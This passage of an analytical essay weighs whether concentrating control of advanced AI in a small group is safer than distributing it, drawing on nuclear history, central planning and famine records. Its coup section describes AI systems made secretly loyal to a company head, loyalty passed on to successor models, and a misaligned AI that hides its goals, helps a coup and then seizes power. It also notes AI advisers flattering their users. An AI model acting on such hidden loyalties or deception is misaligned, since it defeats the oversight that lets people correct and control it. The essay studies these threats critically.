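Making people less violent would do little to reduce the first vulnerability. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because some technologies would let a single person cause it. General protection would therefore require extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and estimates that it would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

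He deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks, the biggest of which is that whoever ran such a surveillance system would have enormous power. Elected governments could run it under a treaty, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that a small unaccountable group should. But a world that avoided concentrating control of the dangerous technology could still concentrate control of the surveillance.

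### Adding up the risks

If each of *n* independent holders has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.99)^*n*, or about 10% for ten holders and 63% for a hundred. On these figures, a monopoly with the same 1% risk would be far safer, and even a monopoly with a 50% risk would be slightly safer than a hundred holders.

The calculation assumes that the holders' risks are independent. If all hundred used the same AI design, and the only danger was a 1% chance of a fatal flaw in it, the total risk would still be 1%. The calculation also treats every holder as equally dangerous. If two of the hundred were responsible for nearly all the danger, keeping the technology from those two would achieve most of the risk reduction that a monopoly could.

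The calculation also leaves out defence and deterrence. Defences that stopped 90% of catastrophes would cut each holder's risk from 1% to 0.1%, and the total risk for a hundred holders from 63% to about 10%. If they stopped 99%, the total would be about 1%, no higher than for a single holder without defences.

Nuclear weapons show how much deterrence might matter. At least five states have had them since 1964. If each had run an independent 1% risk per year of using one in war, the chance of sixty years without any use would have been about 5%. Either the risk was lower than that or the world was lucky, and, as Bostrom notes, scholars disagree about how lucky it was. But in the race models, a holder's risk can rise with the number of competitors, in which case adding up independent risks understates the danger.

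For a thousand-year plan, the length of the period matters at least as much as the number of holders. One holder with a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year has a 63% chance of causing one within a century, the same as a hundred such holders have in one year. A monopoly that kept its yearly risk at 1% would almost certainly cause a catastrophe before the year 3000.

### Attack, defence and superintelligence

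Superintelligence may be harder to share safely than any earlier weapon, because it could invent new weapons. If a state has a hundred missiles, its neighbours can prepare for them. But someone with a superintelligent AI might produce a new pathogen this year, a swarm of tiny drones the next, and then a more powerful AI. Some supporters of concentration argue that a balance among many holders can't last, since the first to find a decisive weapon has a strong reason to use it. Widely shared superintelligence would be stable only if defence beat attack in every domain.

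This condition is very demanding because every new kind of weapon must have an adequate defence. If AI makes twenty new kinds possible, and each independently has a 90% chance of having an adequate defence, the chance that all twenty do is only 12%. Sharing is also hard to undo. Once an AI model's files are public, nobody can recall every copy after learning that one weapon has no defence.

The usual reply is that defenders would have AI too. If one person used AI to design a virus, thousands of other AIs could design vaccines against it, and a large state would have far more computing power than a terrorist. The capability needed to threaten the whole world therefore rises as the rest of the world gets stronger. Past weapons of mass destruction have mostly required the resources of a state, and future ones may too.

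This reply is plausible for cyberattacks, which defenders can sometimes stop by distributing a software update within hours. It is weaker for pandemics. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to manufacture billions of doses and persuade others to take them while the virus spread. Attackers probably have the advantage with some technologies and defenders with others, so it would be a mistake to share everything or nothing. Many people could have access to an AI that helps find and repair software faults, while very few have access to one that can design pathogens.

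Holders could also police one another. A few states with the most capable AI could watch for dangerous projects and stop them, much as nuclear states try to prevent others from getting the bomb. This would work only if those states were much stronger than the people they policed, which would also allow them to dominate those people. Supporters of concentration conclude that some concentration is unavoidable. They may be right, but many people can hold power even when there are few copies of a technology. Millions of people can use an AI that refuses to help with weapons, and an elected body can decide what it refuses. The danger of proliferation is a reason to limit who can remove those restrictions, but not to let the same few people decide everything else.

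### One project is a single point of failure

Putting all development in one project is also dangerous, because the project's AI might be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If it were also far more powerful than any other AI, nobody would have a comparable system to detect the problem or fight back.

Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of building a misaligned superintelligence. With three projects, the chance that at least one does is 27%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, a single project is much safer than three. If two sound systems could contain a bad one, and a catastrophe required all three to fail, three projects would be a hundred times safer than one. So the choice again depends on whether defence can beat attack, except that here the attacker is an AI.

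The benefit of having several projects shrinks if they all train their systems the same way, since a flaw in one would probably appear in the others. Rivals copy each other's methods, and a project in a hurry has little time to try others. The full benefit would require projects that used different methods and weren't racing.

A sole project has one advantage here, which is more time to study the risks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had shown a 1% chance and settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, and without a rival they could have, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

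More time wouldn't have helped with a danger nobody had noticed. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, the yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Ten more years of study would have prevented this only if somebody had questioned the assumption about lithium.

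## How a small group would gain control, and the dangers of the attempt

A monopoly on a dangerous technology might be safer than a race, but trying to create one could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 20% if many groups hold the technology and 5% if one group securely controls it, and that an attempt to gain control has a 10% chance of starting a catastrophic war. If every attempt that avoids war succeeds, trying cuts the total risk from 20% to 14.5%. If only half of the attempts that avoid war succeed, and the rest leave the world as it was, trying raises the total risk to about 21%. The case for concentration therefore depends on finding a route to control that is both fairly safe and likely to work.

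### Why seizing power has needed many people

In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters formally commanded the army, the police and the KGB, but they still needed soldiers willing to shoot. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

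According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, even dictators need other people to fight, carry out orders and keep the economy running, and this dependence spreads power through society. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but the plotters had to persuade those troops to act and everyone else to stay out. Coups almost never succeed in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

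Automation could let a small group take control without persuading many people to help. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A project of that size run with AI workers might need only a handful of people who knew its purpose. If robots also did the fighting and the factory work, people could no longer stop the group by refusing to shoot or holding a general strike.

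### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most direct route is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Forethought imagines an army that replaces its soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. Nobody has to be plotting a coup at this stage. A head of state has legitimate authority over the army, so asking for obedient robots sounds reasonable. It is also hard to specify when a robot should refuse an order, for example when a president and a supreme court disagree about whether an election was valid.

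An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies, because AI systems may soon do most of the work of building their successors. If a chief executive made one generation secretly loyal, it could pass that loyalty on to later ones, including those an army bought. Inspecting the military version might then be too late. In 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and would be hard to build into a major system unnoticed. How long that remains true depends on whether detection improves as fast as concealment, and whether inspectors have AI as good as the company's.

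A few people might also have far better AI than everyone else. If the opponents of a coup had equally good AI, their strategy and defences would be equally good. But rising costs may reduce the number of leading projects, and the first to automate AI research may pull far ahead. Inside a project, researchers now need access to the best models, but leaders could replace them with AI, leaving fewer people with access.

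Safety measures can have the same effect. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to its own staff and selected organisations such as Apple and Google. It wanted them to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. This was probably sensible, but it meant that one company decided who could prepare.

A monopoly created for good reasons could bring all three dangers together. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the US government moves all advanced AI development into a single project for national security. The project's director replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make the military's new systems secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. Since the group chosen to control a technology might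 lose it to someone else, anyone who defends concentration because a particular committee would plan well also has to show that the committee could keep control of its own project.

Fear of the AI might deter some plotters, because a leader who doubts his systems' loyalty would be giving an army to something that could turn on him. But a misaligned system that hid its goals might help with the coup and then take power from the person who launched it, in which case nobody's long-run plan would survive.

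### Gaining control without a coup

A small group could also end up in control without breaking any law. 80,000 Hours distinguishes deliberate power grabs from economic changes that make a few people rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and from *epistemic interference*, meaning anything that stops the public from understanding events well enough to respond.

The economic route relies on compound growth. No country now earns more than about a quarter of world income. If AI let a country with that share grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce more than half of world output in about five years and 99% in about 25. At the same growth rates, a company that started with 1% would pass half in about twenty years. These figures hold only if nobody copies the technology or grows faster by trading with the leader, which is a lot to assume over decades. 80,000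 Hours accepts that these complications make this outcome less likely, but still considers it possible for someone with a monopoly on the best AI.

Epistemic interference would make gradual concentration of power harder to resist. In the fictional example of the nine-member council, the president tries to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on that company's technology, forecast that China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse. The proposal to block the merger is quietly dropped. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers defend it.

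Gradual concentration is less likely than a coup to start a war, because no single step seems worth fighting over, but that also makes it harder to stop. There is also little reason to expect it to produce good planning. People who gain control by winning one market after another may never have thought about the distant future, while people who seize power at least have some aim in mind, though their willingness to seize it may be a sign that the aim is a bad one.

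Power might stay widely spread. AI progress could slow and let other developers catch up, and voters, courts and journalists would try to keep the power they have. 80,000 Hours thinks extreme concentration is likely enough to be very concerning but far from guaranteed. It also warns that resistance can backfire. For example, stronger government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power but may make it easier for a president.

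### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest thing to a historical test is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. An elected government held the bomb, and voters, courts and Congress could overrule that government, so control was not concentrated in the strict sense. But very few Americans knew much about the bomb.

Some officials wanted to give up the monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe the plan in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb, while countries ran power stations on fuel treated to make it useless for weapons. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries,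 so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the agreement broke down. The plan relied on an unproven method of treating the fuel, which turned out to be impossible.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. Violators would be sure to face punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy their nuclear weapons and discuss enforcement afterwards. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that neither side seemed inclined to change its position over the next six months. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission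 voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Each side wanted the other to go first. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was not going to accept a plan that might lock in America's advantage even briefly. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think a deal was possible or desirable. Oppenheimer thought the Americans shared the blame, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes him calling the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

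Rivals would have little reason to trust a group that took control of AI and promised to share it once the danger had passed, even if the group were responsible and sincere. When the United States formally offered to share control of the atomic bomb, it could have stopped partway through, after learning Soviet secrets and before giving up any of its bombs.

### Calls for preventive war

The United States could also have tried to keep its nuclear monopoly by force. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that the idea reached the president. In December 1947 a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that attacking first would be the only generally effective defence against atomic weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to the White House and marked the paragraphs on this point for Truman. He later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything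 by war except peace," and preventive war never became official policy.

Some civilians also wanted to use force or threaten it. One audience member remembered the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing that America should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Blitz disagrees, arguing in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent it.

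Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe, and American planners knew little about where to aim. The United States also had few bombs, only 13 at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. According to Gentile, a 1949 military study estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, and might make the population more determined to fight.

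Some of these restraints would be weaker for a small group with advanced AI. It wouldn't need the public's support, and it might have excellent intelligence about targets. An unaccountable American leadership might have kept the monopoly longer than Truman did, but doing so could have killed millions of people.

### How well the monopolist planned

American leaders did not plan far ahead even when they had no nuclear rival. Most policymakers looked no more than about a decade into the future, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and they often worked from bad information. One war plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Secrecy was so strict that Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Personal vanity mattered too. Baruch rewrote the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy"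 for someone else's plan.

The worst error was overestimating how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to build a bomb soon. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Yet two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

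This ignorance may have helped to keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress could have prompted a war. Knowledge usually improves planning, but here the monopolist might have used it to decide when to attack.

A single case can't settle much, and AI differs from the bomb in important ways. Private companies develop it, people in many countries understand it, and it is already used throughout the economy, all of which should make it harder to monopolise. But an AI monopoly might last much longer. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more of them add little, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop adding to a country's power. A group with a large lead in AI might use it to design better AI and replace reluctant soldiers, which Truman couldn't do with atomic bombs, and also to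 slow down its rivals.

### Why a bid for monopoly invites sabotage

Stalin responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building his own bomb. A state that expected never to catch up might attack instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term *strategic monopoly* for a lead so large that one state could decide its rivals' fate despite their nuclear weapons. They argue that any bid for such a lead through AI would provoke sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

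The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will endanger its rivals if it keeps control of it and everyone if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they think it will work as intended. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the AI superpowers are already in it.

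A frightened state might accept a high risk of war to stop a rival's project. Suppose it values its present position at 100 and expects to lose 70 of that if the project succeeds. If it sabotages the project, it might start a war and lose everything. If there is no war, the sabotage works half the time. On average, the state loses less by sabotaging the project than by waiting if the chance of war is below about 54%. If it expected to lose only 40 from the rival's success, that limit would fall to 25%. Reassuring the state could therefore prevent a war, but Baruch's experience suggests that this is hard to do. Rivals also have more to lose by waiting when a monopoly looks more permanent, and a thousand-year plan needs a very permanent monopoly.

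Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that *mutual assured AI malfunction* is a poor analogy with nuclear deterrence. The post argues that the strategy doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack on a city, but a new data centre might be for medical research, weapons design or both. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but attacking on suspicion may start a war over medical research. Even successful sabotage might only delay the work, so the attacker would have to repeat it.

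Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce these dangers by making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities, and having states say clearly in advance how they would escalate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, the critics have shown that the standoff would be dangerous but not that it can be avoided.

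The argument counts against trying for a monopoly. If the threats work, nobody gets one, and if they fail, the attempt may start a war. A group might still hope to finish before its rivals noticed, but then it would have to hurry and hide its work from outside inspectors. A monopoly was supposed to give its developers time to be careful, but they would have to do the most dangerous part of the work without that time.

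## How planners learn, and how their mistakes are corrected

Even if a small group avoided these dangers and gained secure control of the technology, it would need to know a great deal about the world to plan for centuries. Somebody would also have to notice when a plan was failing and get it changed.

### Knowledge that is hard to send to a planner

In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planning board could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek gave the best-known reply in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He accepted that a well-chosen committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a foreman knows of a machine that nobody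 is using. Such facts can go out of date within hours, and statistics usually leave them out because compilers must group together things that differ in location or quality.

Hayek thought that prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, though few of them know why the price rose. According to Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023), Mount and Reiter made part of this argument precise in 1974 by proving that no system can reach efficient outcomes while communicating less information than competitive markets do. This result is a weaker objection to a planner who can communicate large amounts of information with little effort.

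The importance of Hayek's argument also depends on the plan. Deflecting an asteroid is mostly a matter of physics, which a committee of experts can handle. Moving coastal cities inland over a century would require knowing millions of facts about particular streets, firms and families. Hayek added that economic problems arise only when something changes. A thousand-year plan would have to cope with far more change than the five-year plans of his day.

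### Would AI make central planning work?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI favours central decisions in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that headquarters can use, and it lets headquarters process much more data than human staff could.

Their model compares two ways of running a café chain. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of a manager's effort by *λ*. If managers own their cafés, they have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because they would keep a share *α* of the benefit after a quarrel with headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is sure to produce more if *λ* is greater than 1 + 3*α*. If *α* is 0.2, this condition requires coordination to raise the value of a manager's effort by more than 60%.

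This result applies only if managers can pass on what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that if managers can't, local ownership is always better, as Hayek thought. Headquarters must also be able to process the information. With a hundred cafés and *α* still at 0.2, their condition requires coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés. The figure falls to 2.4 if it can keep track of fifty, and to 1.2 if it can keep track of all hundred.

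Retailing gives some early evidence. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. But if Walmart's central managers misjudge what customers want, people can shop at a competitor, and the managers soon see sales fall. A group without rivals would lose that signal of its mistakes.

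AI could also spread knowledge outwards from headquarters. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that people at headquarters have unspoken know-how too, for example about marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand as well as a large chain does, and might no longer need the chain. This is a good reply about ordinary firms, but it assumes that many people have access to the best AI. A small group that controlled the technology could withhold it.

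A more basic objection from some of Hayek's followers is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something. In 1979 Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway, and people found that they wanted one. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* uses this example to argue that more data about consumers would not have been enough. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, similarly argue that prices form only when people trade. The AI developer Thinking Machines agrees, and expects a centralised intelligence to have the same trouble as earlier central planners (quoted by DBx, 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

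A council with AI workers could run trials, such as testing a hundred new products in a hundred towns. But nobody could test an idea that the council thought was stupid. Morita needed to win over one company, and if Sony had refused, he could have tried another.

Simulations have not settled the question. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a computer planner beat simulated markets in all fifteen artificial economies of the main test. Its average welfare loss was about 0.10, compared with roughly 0.27 to 0.31 for the markets. But the planner had information about how industries depended on one another that the firms lacked. In a typical run, about 41% of industries had no firm, and under the program's assumptions the planner never violated anyone's rights. Fernández Salguero concludes that this is a test of software and shows little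 about real economies.

### Why subordinates mislead rulers

A ruler's subordinates often have a reason to lie about what they know, unlike Hayek's shipper with his half-empty steamers. The Great Leap famine in China shows how much harm such lies can cause.

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Peasants had to join large communes, and tens of millions of them left farming for steelmaking and other industry. Mao had already humiliated colleagues who urged caution, and he promoted enthusiasts. Local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. Ten tonnes of rice per hectare would have been an excellent crop, but the record claim rose from about 25 tonnes in July to about 450 by September.

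*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that all 22 provinces in its data exaggerated their 1958 grain output. Jilin overstated it by 13% and Shandong by more than 300%. Leaders in Beijing knew officials were exaggerating but badly underestimated how much. That November, the vice premier in charge of agriculture allowed for inflated reports and estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million.

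Leaders in Beijing thought they had a grain surplus, so they reduced the area planted with grain and took more from the peasants through procurement, the compulsory sale of grain to the state.

| Year | Deaths above the normal rate | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | up to about 1 million | Increased grain exports |
| 1959 | 4.1 million | Raised procurement by at least 10%, though the harvest fell by 15%, and exported a record 4.2 million tons |
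| 1960 | 10.1 million | Cut procurement slightly and exported another 2.7 million tons |
| 1961 | about 2 million | Cut procurement again, imported 5.8 million tons and began nationwide relief |

The grain exported in 1959 alone would have fed about 20 million people for a year, at 200 kilograms per person. Estimates of total deaths range from 16 million to 30 million.

To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues compared Beijing's decisions about moving grain between provinces with provincial officials' decisions about selling it back to hungry villages. Provincial officials were selling more grain back to the worst-hit areas by 1959 at the latest, but Beijing's transfers did not favour the starving provinces until 1961. The researchers conclude that local officials knew about the famine and Beijing did not.

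Leaders' actions are imperfect evidence of what they knew, because leaders who knew and didn't care might have acted the same way. Fan and colleagues doubt that Beijing was indifferent. It had sent grain to flooded provinces in 1954, and Mao reversed most of his policies once he accepted that people were starving. But some of Beijing's ignorance was its own fault. A few reports of shortages arrived in 1959, and the government told the officials concerned to solve the problem, then believed them when they said they had.

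Nearly every other source of information had failed by then. The state had closed the private grain markets, so people could not see the shortage in rising prices. Newspapers were full of reports of record harvests. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders, but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports in 1959, Mao purged him, and officials went on lying. In the end Mao sent his own bodyguards home to see what was happening in their villages.

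Ambition seems to have made the famine worse in some provinces. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) compared provinces by the rank of the officials who governed them. Full members of the party's Central Committee had little hope of rising further, because the Politburo above them had only about twenty members, mostly veterans of the revolution (Farley 2011, *Displays of Loyalty…*). Alternate members, one rank lower, could still become full members. Their provinces handed over about 3% more excess grain, which corresponds to roughly 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people, or about 33,000 deaths in a province of 30 million. The comparison can't rule out every other difference between provinces, but it suggests that ordinary careerists, as well as fanatics, can give a ruler fatal misinformation.

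Repression can make the problem worse over time. In the model from *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a dictator who represses opponents has more to lose if he falls from power, so he values loyalty in his subordinates more and competence less. This makes bad decisions more likely, even if he is rational.

Autocracies still seem to exaggerate their success. Luis Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported growth with changes in the light that satellites recorded at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and Martinez estimates that they overstated annual growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy really grew by 4% a year would then report 5.4%, and after twenty years it would claim that its economy had almost tripled when it had only slightly more than doubled. Some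 of these figures are probably meant for foreigners, and the ruler may have better ones. But a government that publishes false statistics makes it harder for outsiders to point out its mistakes.

### Would a truthful AI adviser solve the problem?

Supporters of concentration reply that Mao's officials lied because he could promote or ruin them, whereas an AI adviser would have no career to protect. They also argue that an AI clever enough to invent new technologies would have to be good at telling truth from wishful thinking, and that its owner would probably have to ask for flattery to get it. In their view, if many of the deaths under past dictatorships resulted from ignorance rather than cruelty, an honest superintelligence could have prevented them.

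This argument is convincing for the kind of mistake that caused the famine. A ruler with satellites and good AI could check the rice harvest without asking officials, and if machines did the farming, the ruler could get yield data directly from them.

It is less convincing when the ruler needs to know what people think. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning attracts autocrats because it seems to reveal what their subjects want without free debate or elections. But the data may reflect the regime's own ideology, and rulers may be unable to see the bias. Suppose a council plans to move ten million people away from the coast. Frightened residents praise the plan online, an AI trained on their messages reports strong support, and the council punishes the few who object. The next round of messages is even more favourable. A very capable AI might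 realise that people were afraid, but it still couldn't be sure what they would have said if they weren't.

The AI might also flatter the group. Today's models often flatter their users, partly because developers train them on answers that people liked. Future training may fix this, but a group that wanted a loyal AI would have to reward loyalty without rewarding agreement.

Approval from several advisers is stronger evidence that a plan is good if the advisers make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of a ruler's plans are good, and an adviser approves every good plan but also 80% of the bad ones. One adviser's approval then raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to only 56%. Approval from ten such advisers raises it to 90% if their mistakes are independent, but still only to 56% if they are copies of one AI and always agree. A group that had taken over or shut down every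 rival developer might have only copies of one AI to consult.

Good advice also doesn't prevent harm when a ruler's goals are terrible. Acemoglu (2023) points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible while five million people starved. Honest advice and perfect data might have helped him take even more.

### Growth under autocrats and democrats

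If autocrats make bigger mistakes and correct them more slowly, this should show up in economic growth. Growth is a poor measure of planning for the next thousand years, but economists have good data on it, and it depends partly on whether governments abandon failed policies.

Democracies seem to do somewhat better economically, on average. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, so democracy can look harmful if the slump continues, or helpful if a recovery was coming anyway. The researchers therefore compared countries with similar recent growth. They found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% in the long run, which is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year if spread over 25 years. They got similar results when they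 used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to isolate the effect.

Studies disagree about democracy's effect on growth, and their estimates vary with the countries and methods chosen. Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni (2020), in *Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, combined about 2,000 estimates from 188 studies and found a positive effect on average. False statistics probably make democracy's advantage look smaller than it is, because a country that stops exaggerating its growth when it becomes a democracy will seem to grow more slowly than before.

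Who leads a country also seems to matter more in autocracies than in democracies. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Elections and coups often happen because of the economy, but the timing of these deaths is close to random, so a change in growth afterwards is more likely to be due to the change of leader. Growth changed unusually sharply after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders. Across all the leaders, a one-standard-deviation improvement in leader quality raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

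Later work makes it harder to credit or blame particular leaders. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what the leader contributed, and that few leaders' effects can be distinguished from chance. Autocracies as a group could still have more varied results. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance*, found that growth varies more between less democratic countries, and more from year to year within them.

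A defender of concentration might see that variety as an opportunity. Suppose democracies always grow by 3% a year, while half of autocracies grow by 7% and the other half shrink by 1%. After 25 years the democracies are about 2.1 times as rich as before. The successful autocracies are 5.4 times as rich and the failures have lost more than a fifth of their income, so on average the autocracies are 3.1 times as rich. In this example autocracies do better on average, and other countries can copy the successful ones. But a small group that controlled the whole world would produce only one outcome, with no neighbour to copy if it failed.

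### Ideas that survive across a border

Some historians think modern science and industry began in Europe partly because Europeans had neighbouring states to copy or escape to. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) contrasts China's voyages with those of Christopher Columbus. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming government sent seven huge fleets as far as East Africa. The voyages stopped after a court faction that opposed them won, and there was no other Chinese ruler to revive them. Columbus eventually got his ships from Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

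Thinkers could cross borders too. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's work in 1633, a Dutch firm printed his next major book in Leiden. In *A Culture of Growth*, Joel Mokyr (2016) argues that political division worked so well because European scholars still belonged to one intellectual community. They wrote to each other and mostly shared Latin, so an idea that survived in one city could reach readers in all the others.

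Portuguese and Spanish experts correctly said that Asia was much farther away than Columbus claimed, and he survived only because an unknown continent was in between. A well-informed committee with authority over all of Europe would have had good reason to refuse him. This supports the view that some knowledge comes only from trying things that experts reject. But the example also illustrates the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic actor to decide for everyone. Contact with Europeans brought conquest and disease that killed millions of people in the Americas.

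The general argument has other weaknesses. India was divided for long periods without having an industrial revolution, so division isn't enough. China produced printing, gunpowder and the compass, often under large and stable dynasties. Ending the Ming voyages may have been sensible, since they cost a great deal, earned little and competed with defence against the Mongols. Chinese merchants kept trading overseas despite official bans, so the court couldn't stop all overseas trade. Europe's rivalries led to repeated wars, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed several million people.

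There is only one Europe and one China to compare, so we can't tell from the history how much political division contributed. The argument is most persuasive for ideas that are cheap to try and can't hurt many people if they fail, like a book or a new kind of ship. It doesn't justify having many independent groups test engineered viruses.

### Better forecasts and better correction

A small group with excellent AI might make fewer mistakes than a divided world but leave more of them uncorrected. Suppose the group makes ten major decisions at the start of each century and gets 90% of them right, but never discovers its mistakes. A more open society gets only 70% right, but every twenty years it finds and reverses half of its remaining mistakes. After a thousand years, the group has about ten bad decisions still in force, while the open society has made about thirty and reversed nearly all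 of them.

That comparison assumes that the open society survives long enough to correct its mistakes. If one mistake in thirty kills everyone, the open society has about a 63% chance of being destroyed within the thousand years, compared with 28% for the small group. Good forecasts matter most for mistakes that nobody survives, such as releasing a sufficiently deadly pathogen, while for almost all other mistakes it matters more to be able to find and reverse them.

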